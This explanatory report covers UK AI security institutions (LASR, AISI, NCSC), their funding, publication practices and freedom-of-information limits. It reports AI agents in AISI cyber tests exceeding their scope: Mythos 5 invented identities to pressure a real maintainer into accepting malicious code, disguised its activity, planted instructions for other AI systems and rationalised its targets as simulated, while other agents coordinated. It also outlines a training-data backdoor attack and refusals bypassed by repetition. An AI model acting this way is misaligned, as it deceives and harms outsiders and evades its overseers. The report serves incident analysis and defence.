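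No later total for LASR's funding seems to be public either. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* covers the AI security funding in the October 2026 Budget and doesn't mention LASR. The laboratory may still have received money through the budgets of its member departments. The £120 million in new funding for AISI is more than 14 times LASR's initial funding.

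In the same Budget, the government committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic offered to support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a developer less than the same amount in cash, but their stated value makes the private contribution measurable. Without a similar figure for LASR, nobody outside the partnership can tell whether the catalytic model has worked.

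### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

LASR's mission covers security risks "to and from AI". Risks to AI include criminals secretly altering the model that a hospital uses to read X-rays. Risks from AI include criminals using a model to break into the hospital's network, which is the kind of attack AISI's cyber ranges test.

LASR's public work is mostly about the first. LASR itself defines AI security as protecting AI systems, models, infrastructure and data from attack. The three research areas in LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* all fit that definition:

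- AI supply chain security deals with hidden risks in the models, data and software that an organisation gets from others.
- Agentic AI security deals with attacks on AI agents and their misuse.
- AI infrastructure security means protecting the computers, networks and access controls that AI runs on, not using AI to protect power stations.

Some of LASR's work concerns the second problem. At the start, the Turing planned to explore safeguards to stop people from using models maliciously. Research on agents concerns both problems, because an attacker who takes control of a company's agent can use it to attack the company's other systems.

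### The report on AI supply chains

The most substantial published result is *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, with support from LASR. It examines what an AI system is made of, who supplies each part, and where an attacker or a failure could do harm.

The researchers surveyed 18 participants from 13 organisations, then held a workshop with experts from government, industry and start-ups. They used the discussion to divide the supply chain into five layers.

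| Layer | What it includes | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers and small devices | Tampered firmware (the software built into a device) |
| Compute infrastructure | The cloud or in-house systems that AI runs on | Malicious or abandoned open-source packages |
| AI core | Data, algorithms and the model | Poisoned training data |
| Deployment | Putting the system into service and managing it | File formats that let an attacker insert code into a model |
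| Integration and user interfaces | Connections to people and other software | Unsafe plug-ins |

The main finding is that organisations increasingly depend on parts they don't control and often can't inspect. In the survey, 78 per cent of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28 per cent reported changing a supplier over trust or compliance problems.

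These percentages are less precise than they sound. If all 18 participants answered, they represent 14 and five people, some of whom worked for the same organisation. Even with a random sample of 18, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 55 to 91 per cent. This sample wasn't random, and people who attend a workshop on AI supply chains may be unusually aware of what they don't know. The survey supports the claim that poor visibility is common among the participants, but can't show how common it is across British industry.

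#### How a poisoned model could reach an operator

One of the report's case studies explains how an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called a trigger. Suppose the invented water company wants a model that reads its sensors and warns of contamination:

1. The attacker gets into the training data before the supplier uses it. He adds examples of contaminated water that are wrongly labelled as clean, and each contains the same small, unusual pattern in the readings.
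2. The supplier trains the model, which learns to treat that pattern as a sign of clean water.
3. The supplier tests the model on ordinary readings. The pattern doesn't appear in them, so the model does well.
4. The water company installs it.
5. Later, the attacker reproduces the pattern in the live readings, and the model reports that contaminated water is clean.

An attacker could also upload a poisoned model to a public repository, or poison the data that a company uses to adapt a model to its needs. Poisoning the company's data is a particular problem because the model may have already passed its safety checks.

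Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend a bill of materials for AI, which lists the models, datasets and other components in a system. The water company could then quickly check whether it was using a dataset reported as poisoned. The list wouldn't reveal poisoning that nobody had noticed. Filters can block known triggers, but a careful attacker would keep the trigger secret. For unknown backdoors, the company would have to rely on continuous monitoring and other safeguards, such as laboratory tests of the water.

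The case studies apply the five layers to plausible attacks. They aren't experiments, and they don't show how often poisoning would succeed or how much it would cost. Some of the report's example incidents were attacks on fairly conventional software. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders put malicious code into an update that many governments and companies installed. In 2022, attackers published a fake component for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, and stole information from developers' machines. The report's advice to build on existing cyber security practice is sound, since an organisation that checks its software suppliers carefully would already avoid some of these attacks.

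The report also has less official weight than the NCSC's advice. It includes a disclaimer that its views don't necessarily reflect the position of LASR or the government.

### Cisco's white paper and the start-up programmes

Cisco has published a second LASR-supported document, a white paper called "AI Supply Chain Security: From Visibility to Action". It follows on from the taxonomy, covering what organisations should do once they know what their AI depends on. Cisco says the public sector is adopting AI rapidly and needs secure foundations to match, and it invites readers to build "operational controls" with its help. Cisco sells such controls, so the paper is best read partly as marketing, but it is useful evidence of LASR's priorities because it covers the same subject as Plexal and Oxford's report.

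LASR also supports small companies. A 2025 call for applicants offered them funding, mentoring, a secure testbed for their products, and a workspace in London. Cisco lists the call's three subjects as ways for AI agents to identify and trust one another, protection for the systems that build and run AI, and protection of data. The deadline was 9 July, and the programme was due to begin in August.

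A second call, on supply chains, followed on 1 December, according to LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025). Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names Mind Foundry, Secure Agentics and Tikos Technologies among the companies chosen. Secure Agentics makes software that watches AI agents and intervenes if they behave in unintended ways or an attacker takes them over. Tikos examines a model's internal workings for signs of weaknesses or possible misuse.

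LASR's choice of these companies shows what it thinks is worth developing, but independent tests against realistic attacks would be needed to show that their products work.

### How much of the work concerns infrastructure

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* says that balancing the risks and benefits of AI in critical national infrastructure is a growing priority. The industries it lists for its workshop include transport and finance, but not energy, water or health. Most of the weaknesses it describes could affect any organisation that uses AI.

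It comes closest to covering operational technology in its warning about edge computing, which runs AI on small devices such as sensors instead of in a data centre. These devices often lack security updates and monitoring because they have little memory or power. Some stay in use in critical systems after their makers stop supporting them. The NCSC has a similar concern about old industrial equipment, but these devices also make some decisions themselves.

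Several other parts of LASR's work have some relevance to infrastructure. Tikos is developing its product for defence, critical national infrastructure and finance. The work on AI infrastructure security could help protect data centres, which the government has designated as critical national infrastructure. Before LASR began, researchers in Belfast were already studying how to protect connected devices from malicious software, and how to prove mathematically that AI in self-driving vehicles meets set requirements. That research shows relevant expertise but is not a LASR result.

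LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* announces a collaboration with Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on "AI security research and demonstrator projects from the North West". A demonstrator is a working example built to show that an idea is practical. This may be the most promising project for industrial systems, but it has the least public detail. The announcement gives no results and doesn't say whether any of the work will involve industrial equipment.

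| Work | What is public |
|---|---|
| Plexal and Oxford's supply chain report | Published findings |
| Cisco's supply chain white paper | Published paper |
| Ten Oxford doctorates | Announcement of the students' broad subject |
| Start-up programmes | Calls for applicants and names of some companies |
| Cisco, GCHQ and NCSC collaboration | Announcement only |

#### The Manchester connection

No public document appears to link LASR to the AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence planned for Manchester. The centre would still be a natural place to base the North West collaboration, since the NCSC is also expanding in the city. McFadden had already presented cyber security as a source of growth for the region in his 2025 speech *Cyber is a poster child for growth*.

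The University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre* describes a separate centre that will study how people and AI can work together, including in national security. Its subject is different from cyber security, and it has no evident connection with LASR.

The NCSC may also be doing relevant research of its own. It has advertised for a "Cyber Physical AI Researcher" in Manchester (GCHQ, *NCSC Cyber Physical AI Researcher*). "Cyber-physical" usually refers to systems in which computers control physical processes, such as a treatment works. The job title suggests that the NCSC wants staff with expertise in AI and these systems, so some British research on this problem may be happening outside LASR and out of public view.

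### Does LASR test frontier models before release?

There is no public evidence that LASR measures the capabilities of unreleased models. Its stated research areas and its published supply chain report are about securing AI that organisations build, buy or use. The testbed in the 2025 programme was for checking the participating companies' work.

LASR may still have tested such a model, since GCHQ and the NCSC may keep some of its research secret. But nothing in its public work suggests that such tests are a large part of its job.

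### Does LASR duplicate AISI?

When LASR was one day old, *Telecoms.com* remarked that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. Its article, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, also complained that the official announcement was vague about the threats LASR would study. The criticism was reasonable at the time, but it compared AISI with a laboratory that was still only a plan.

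The published work since then mostly answers it. AISI's cyber tests measure what an attacker could do with a powerful model, while the supply chain report helps an organisation judge whether it can trust the AI it has installed. The invented water company would need both. It could use AISI's results to decide how quickly to fix its login page, and LASR's to question the supplier of its contamination model. LASR's programmes also help small companies develop products, whereas AISI's grants go to researchers and non-profits.

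LASR and AISI both have "AI security" in their names, but LASR uses the term mainly to mean protecting AI from attackers, while AISI's remit includes protecting the public from harmful uses of AI.

AISI and LASR still overlap in their research on model security. AISI and the Turing have studied tampering with training data together, and a case study in LASR's supply chain report covers the same subject. Both AISI and LASR are also interested in monitoring AI agents. Some duplication is useful because a second team may find a weakness that the first one missed, but it becomes wasteful if the teams don't know about each other's work. AISI's place in LASR should help keep them informed, though Oxford's list of the partners doesn't include AISI, so its role may be fairly small. Coordination on agents will become harder once the National Agentic Security Unit starts work, because a third public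 body will be involved.

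## When AISI's tests reached real systems

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one. Across 122 runs, it asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes both ranges as imitations of corporate networks, so the exercise probably didn't include industrial equipment.

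The agents had open internet access, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, and a real attacker can go online and download tools.

### What the agents did

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. The split by run comes from AISI's report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

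| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, much more often than the other models. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

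In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and hid instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

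The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped the agents.

The attack didn't help the model with its task. According to a reader's summary of AISI's technical report, posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Mythos 5 did not retrieve the data in any of the runs where it broke the rules.

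AISI had given all the agents internet access, so none had to break out of its test environment. The three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July happened for a different reason. A configuration mistake in another company's test environment had let Claude models reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### How AISI found and stopped it

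On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models, then searched the records of every run with automated tools and by hand.

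That was a quick response to the alert, but the agents had started three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. According to the reader's summary, AISI also brought in the NCSC, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, the developers and CAISI. The summary is a blog comment and therefore a weak source, but these are the bodies one would expect AISI to call. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, a week after discovering it.

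### AISI's own mistakes

In its August report, AISI partly blames its own test setup. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, wouldn't need that instruction.

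AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning from its study of cheating, published four days before the incident began. Attempts to deceive real people were new, but AISI already knew that a misconfigured task could lead an agent to exceed its permitted limits.

### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

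During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If it really believed this, better information about its surroundings might have stopped it. AISI tested this idea in a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which it released on 23 October.

The researchers used the summary of its earlier work that a model receives during a long task:

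1. They took the record of the July attack up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They made up to 16 such edits.
3. They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the response to each action.
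4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which AISI rightly finds concerning. But the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of evidence had not stopped it in any. There was no such instruction in July. One would probably have helped a lot, though it wouldn't have been safe to rely on it alone.

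Järviniemi and colleagues think the results support the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some would presumably have favoured the opposite view.

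Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in only three, all made by Anthropic.

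One of the seven was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not given AISI before the model's September launch. AISI had therefore gained access by late October. Narayan's announcement earlier that month had left it unclear whether AISI had access.

Anthropic found a larger difference between models in its own replays. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Other models may have behaved worse in AISI's study because AISI gave them a summary of an attack already well under way, and a model may be more likely to finish such an attack than to begin one.

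According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the technology blogger Willison, it was unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised in July that it was acting against real people. The October experiments can't fully answer this, because the replays really were simulated and a model that noticed would have been right to doubt the edits. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. Mythos 5's written reasoning isn't a complete record of why it acted either, and in many of the attacks the model never mentioned possible harm.

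The findings are also relevant to how well developers can monitor their agents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. These claims concern different incidents and may concern different monitors. METR may be able to clarify this, as AISI was giving it the records for an independent review.

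### The changes to AISI's tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes, with support from the NCSC.

Under the first change, staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and the ranges have finer controls over what an agent can reach. AISI said in August that it already used such controls in all its other tests, so only the cyber ranges, where agents were most likely to attack something, had lacked them.

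AISI has also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. The third change is that staff now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. This doesn't depend on fixing the models' alignment. AISI (2026) says in its October post on the causes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

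AISI describes all this as one phase of continuing work. It had resumed "most" testing by 1 October, so some tests were still on hold. In August it had also begun checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. AISI used the new approach in the Zero Energy tests in November, running them with the internet off and monitoring the agents.

The pause may help explain why AISI published no new cyber time horizons between July and late October. It also complicates the dispute over access to American models. Infosecurity Magazine linked the resumption of testing in October to the end of an American block, but AISI had also just lifted its own pause.

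### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

On 28 September, AISI published a test, run entirely in simulation, of whether OpenAI's models would also attack outsiders without being asked. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

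The difference probably reflects skill as well as inclination. The rates measure completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it didn't try more often.

OpenAI says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, since Astra might break fewer rules in general and still be worse in this situation, where a hard security task gives it a reason to attack an uninvolved third party.

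Astra may also have realised that the targets weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an evaluation that is probably the same test or a later version of it, with 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. They recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation.

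### The NCSC's response and the joint plan

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the recent incidents at AISI and elsewhere by calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected. "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough," he said. AISI had discovered its own incident after the fact, though Whitehouse didn't name the institute.

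On 12 October, Narayan announced that DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would together "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that many details were still undecided. The planned National Agentic Security Unit has much the same job.

A joint plan would have to cover incidents that go unnoticed for a long time. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations had repeatedly reported such incidents months after they happened, citing the example of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal. AISI was faster, taking three days to detect its incident and another week to disclose it. Swaelens argued that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless organisations also monitored their agents.

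### Testing on infrastructure

Power and water companies face a harder version of AISI's problem. A realistic test needs outside connections, because a real attacker can use them to look up the manual for an unfamiliar controller or to get in through the link a supplier uses for remote maintenance. A test without either kind of connection may understate the danger.

A connected test near working controllers would be much more dangerous than AISI's was. In July, the agent needed a person to approve its code, and the person refused, but many industrial controllers carry out any command that reaches them. Engineers also can't take back contaminated water once it has left the treatment works, whereas they can delete malicious code from a website.

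Operators would also have less time to respond. AISI took about an hour to stop its agents after the alert, while the attack in Booz Allen's laboratory took 16 minutes. An operator who responded as quickly as AISI could be more than 40 minutes too late.

Telling the agent which machines are real may not be enough either. A good simulation of a plant looks like a real one, and Mythos 5 kept attacking despite repeated evidence that its target was real.

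American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on this kind of risk on 16 October. It recommends limiting AI agents to a short list of approved addresses, reached through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also advises against using AI to test the controls that confine other agents where a stray action could harm critical systems. That principle would rule out most tests beside live industrial equipment.

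The alternative, an isolated copy of the plant, needn't lose much realism. Testers could replace the open internet with a stored library of tools and manuals. The industrial part of a well-run plant shouldn't have open internet access anyway, so disconnecting it loses less realism than disconnecting the office.

The copy itself can contain details that give an agent access to real systems. Suppose the invented water company copies its real settings into a test plant. They include the address and password of the supplier's maintenance server, which also connects to working plants. An agent that gets stuck might find them, treat the server as part of the exercise and log in. The company would have to replace those details with fake ones before the test, and block outgoing connections in case it missed any.

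## What is published and what stays private

Within a week of discovering its July incident, AISI published a technical report on it. Most of its findings take longer to reach the public, and some never do. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out the basic policy. AISI aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, without proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and keeps the details of its methods confidential.

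In practice, AISI has become more open. In spring 2024 it wouldn't name the models it had tested. By the end of 2026 it was publishing the dollar cost of an attack by a named model.

### Who sees which findings

AISI gives the most detail in its technical reports. Its 1 December 2026 report on Zero Energy covers the test's flaws as well as its results. For example, according to Help Net Security, AISI disclosed that a router error let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network.

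Other results appear in shorter posts, such as the one on GPT-5.5, which Digital Today dates to 30 April 2026. The post gives scores and a few examples, including a reverse-engineering task that GPT-5.5 solved in 10 minutes 22 seconds. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the tasks are private.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025 combined results from more than 30 systems to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's defences and more than seven hours to get past another's. AISI didn't name either system, although a company choosing an AI supplier would want to know which was which.

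Some findings go only to the developer, and outsiders learn about them mainly when the company publishes a summary. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI had been unable to check the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Developers may not hear everything either. When AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024, it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might affect national security.

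Even less is public about briefings within government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions coordination on national security with experts including the NCSC, but describes no briefings. The closest thing to a dated example is AISI's February 2026 estimate that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. AISI tracks this rate partly to help governments prepare, so officials may well have seen the figure before the public did in May.

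There is no public example of a classified assessment based on AISI's tests. Even the NCSC's public assessment of May 2025 doesn't mention AISI. Classified work probably connects what a model can do with what particular attackers want. AISI has said that working out in detail how a model could contribute to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, often requires highly sensitive information about who might cause it.

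### AISI's published cyber evaluations

The table covers the main cyber evaluations AISI published up to early December 2026. "Before" means that AISI tested the model before its release, even if the results came out afterwards. A dash means that no particular omission is known.

| Published | Model | Tested before or after release | Tests reported | Missing from the public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
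| February 2024 | Unnamed models | After | Help with separate stages of an attack, as judged by experts | Model names and scores |
| May 2024 | Five models under colour names | After | Cyber tasks | Names of models and companies |
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before | Joint tests with the American institute | Details of AISI's private tasks |
| December 2024 | o1 | Before | Joint tests with the American institute | Details of AISI's private tasks |
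| December 2025 | More than 30 systems, combined | Both | Narrow tasks, time horizons, part of a cyber range | Some model names, details of high-risk tasks |
| March 2026 | Seven models | Not clear | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Before | Narrow tasks, both ranges | Number of attempts on Cooling Tower |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Before | Narrow tasks, The Last Ones | Details of AISI's private tasks |
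| May 2026 | Later Mythos Preview checkpoint, GPT-5.5 | Not clear for the checkpoint | Time horizons, both ranges | Where the failed attempts on Cooling Tower stopped |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | After | Narrow tasks, The Last Ones | Scores on AISI's other ranges |
| July 2026 | Five closed models | Not clear | Rates of cheating on cyber tasks | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | After, but before its weights were public | ExploitBench, The Last Ones | Score on the narrow suite |
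| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before | Unsanctioned attacks in simulation | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Before, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Results from the other new ranges |

Where the last column mentions only private tasks, this follows from AISI's general policy and not from a statement about that particular test.

The table has a gap of almost 16 months. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) index of posts lists no separate cyber report on a new model between those on o1 in December 2024 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI was testing models throughout, but the public got mostly combined results and whatever developers chose to include in their own reports.

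#### Models without a report of their own

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, and by October it had done this several times. It didn't publish results from a pre-release test of a named model until November.

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 systems. Its index to that date lists separate reports on the capabilities of only two named models before release, plus a study of whether three Claude models behaved as intended. Most of the systems therefore seem to have had no public AISI report of their own.

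Later posts include several models only for comparison, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the results for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.3-Codex in the July study of open-weight models. Ministers have said that AISI had early access to Fable 5 and was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but as of late that month the index listed no separate report on either model. No title or summary in the index names a Google model, although AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

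When AISI doesn't publish a separate report on a model, readers can't tell whether the result was unremarkable or withheld. A report takes staff time, and a model that does no better than its predecessor may not deserve one, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that AISI is hiding anything alarming.

### How long publication takes

AISI sometimes gives the date of the work as well as the date of publication, which makes it possible to measure the delay.

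| Finding | Date of the work | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests of five unnamed models | April 2024 | 20 May 2024 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Time horizons doubling every 8 months, at 50 per cent reliability | November 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| The same doubling time, at 80 per cent reliability | November 2025 | May 2026 | About 6 months |
| Time horizons doubling every 4.7 months | February 2026 | May 2026 | About 3 months |
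| Open-weight models trailing by 6 to 10 months | 2025 | July 2026 | At least 6 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 10–13 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 18 days |

The April 2024 date comes from AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The shortest delays are about as short as careful work allows. In October 2024, AISI said that its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while its deepest tests took several weeks. Staff save time by writing and reviewing a draft report before they receive the model. Eighteen days is therefore fast for a test as complicated as Zero Energy.

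The three-month delay in publishing the 4.7-month doubling time mattered more, because at that rate time horizons grow by more than half in three months. A company planning in April would still have been using the older public figure of 8 months, although the best models were already improving faster than that.

The delay in publishing test results on open-weight models probably did less harm. In December 2025, AISI published an estimate, based on outside data, that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. AISI had found a longer lag in its own tests of cyber skill, so anyone who relied on the public figure would have prepared too early, which is safer than preparing too late.

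These examples may make AISI look quicker than it is, because a finding that it never publishes has no delay to measure.

### Reasons for withholding

#### Helping attackers

AISI left the details of high-risk tasks out of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to prevent misuse, but it does publish some information that an attacker could use. In July 2026, it reported that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also reported that V4-Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

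A criminal might find both facts useful, but could discover them in an afternoon. Defenders are less likely to run the experiment themselves, so they gain more from publication. Publishing AISI's report on weaknesses in its own cloud platform is also easy to justify, because its engineers had fixed those they confirmed.

The jailbreaking technique that AISI published in February 2026 is a harder case, because an attacker could try to copy it. Security researchers often publish such work so that others can build defences. AISI's decision to publish shows that it weighs the risk of helping attackers against the benefits of publication.

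#### Developers' secrets

AISI gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, and limits access to named staff who need it. This protects a company's plans before a launch.

The models AISI tested in May 2024 were already available to anyone. AISI still declined to name them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) lists five, identified as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. The number is uncertain, because AISI wrote in October 2024 that it had reported on four.

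Six months after using colour names for models, AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic continued to give AISI its models. So AISI doesn't necessarily lose access when it names a model. Companies may still object when a result is embarrassing, which could be one reason AISI didn't say whose safeguards had lasted only 10 minutes. Another is that naming the system would have shown attackers which one to choose.

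#### Spoiling a test

If a developer trained a model on AISI's tasks, even by accident, the model's next score would mean little. When AISI tests a closed model, the task text normally passes through the developer's computers, so AISI wants guarantees that developers won't keep a record of it. AISI also wants to tell them enough about its methods to earn their trust without revealing everything.

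What AISI publishes fits this reason well. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and describes the number and difficulty of its narrow tasks, but it doesn't release the full set of tasks.

Secrecy may be hard to maintain because models can uncover details of their surroundings. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute and a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

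There is less to protect once models have beaten a test, so AISI gave up little by describing Zero Energy in detail.

#### National security

Outsiders can't properly test this reason without seeing what AISI has withheld. But AISI published the models' names, times and costs for the Zero Energy results, even though the results are obviously important to national security. It evidently doesn't keep a capability secret just because it is dangerous. AISI is more likely to withhold information about specific targets or about how a hostile state might use the capability.

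AISI also wrote that the Astra models' "capabilities likely exceed what we have shared", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had just called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", so it more likely meant that the test understated the models' abilities than that it was keeping results secret.

These reasons don't explain the delay in publishing the new doubling time, because the figure reveals no task, company secret or method of attack. The delay is more likely to have an ordinary cause, such as a shortage of staff time or a wish to see whether the next models fitted the trend.

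### Freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. Since AISI's move in July 2026, requests about its work should go to the Cabinet Office.

Officials can still refuse a request under several sections of the Act. Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial interests, section 24 covers national security, and section 22A covers continuing research that the authority plans to publish. For each of these, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. Section 41 covers information that somebody else supplied in confidence, which could include a developer's technical details. The Act has no separate public interest test for section 41, but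 the law of confidence has its own public interest defence.

GCHQ is outside the Act. Section 84 excludes it by name from the definition of a government department, and it isn't on the list of public authorities in Schedule 1. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so nobody has a right under the Act to information from the NCSC.

Section 23 extends this protection to other bodies' files by exempting information that GCHQ supplied to them, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. The exemption has no public interest test, and an authority can often refuse even to confirm that it holds such information.

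Suppose a journalist asks the Cabinet Office when AISI began testing GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range. To withhold the date, officials would need to find an exemption that applied and, in most cases, justify using it. If the journalist also asked for the NCSC's comments on the range's design, officials could refuse under section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act, however strong the public interest in disclosure. As AISI works more closely with the NCSC, more of AISI's own files therefore become exempt from disclosure.

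LASR is a partnership, so a request has to go to one of its members. The Act covers the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, but not Plexal, which is a private company. Anything the universities received from GCHQ would again fall under section 23.

### Questions from Parliament

Commons select committees can question AISI and its ministers in public. The Business and Trade Committee and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee both did so in writing in September 2026. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee examines the Cabinet Office, so it could reasonably question them too.

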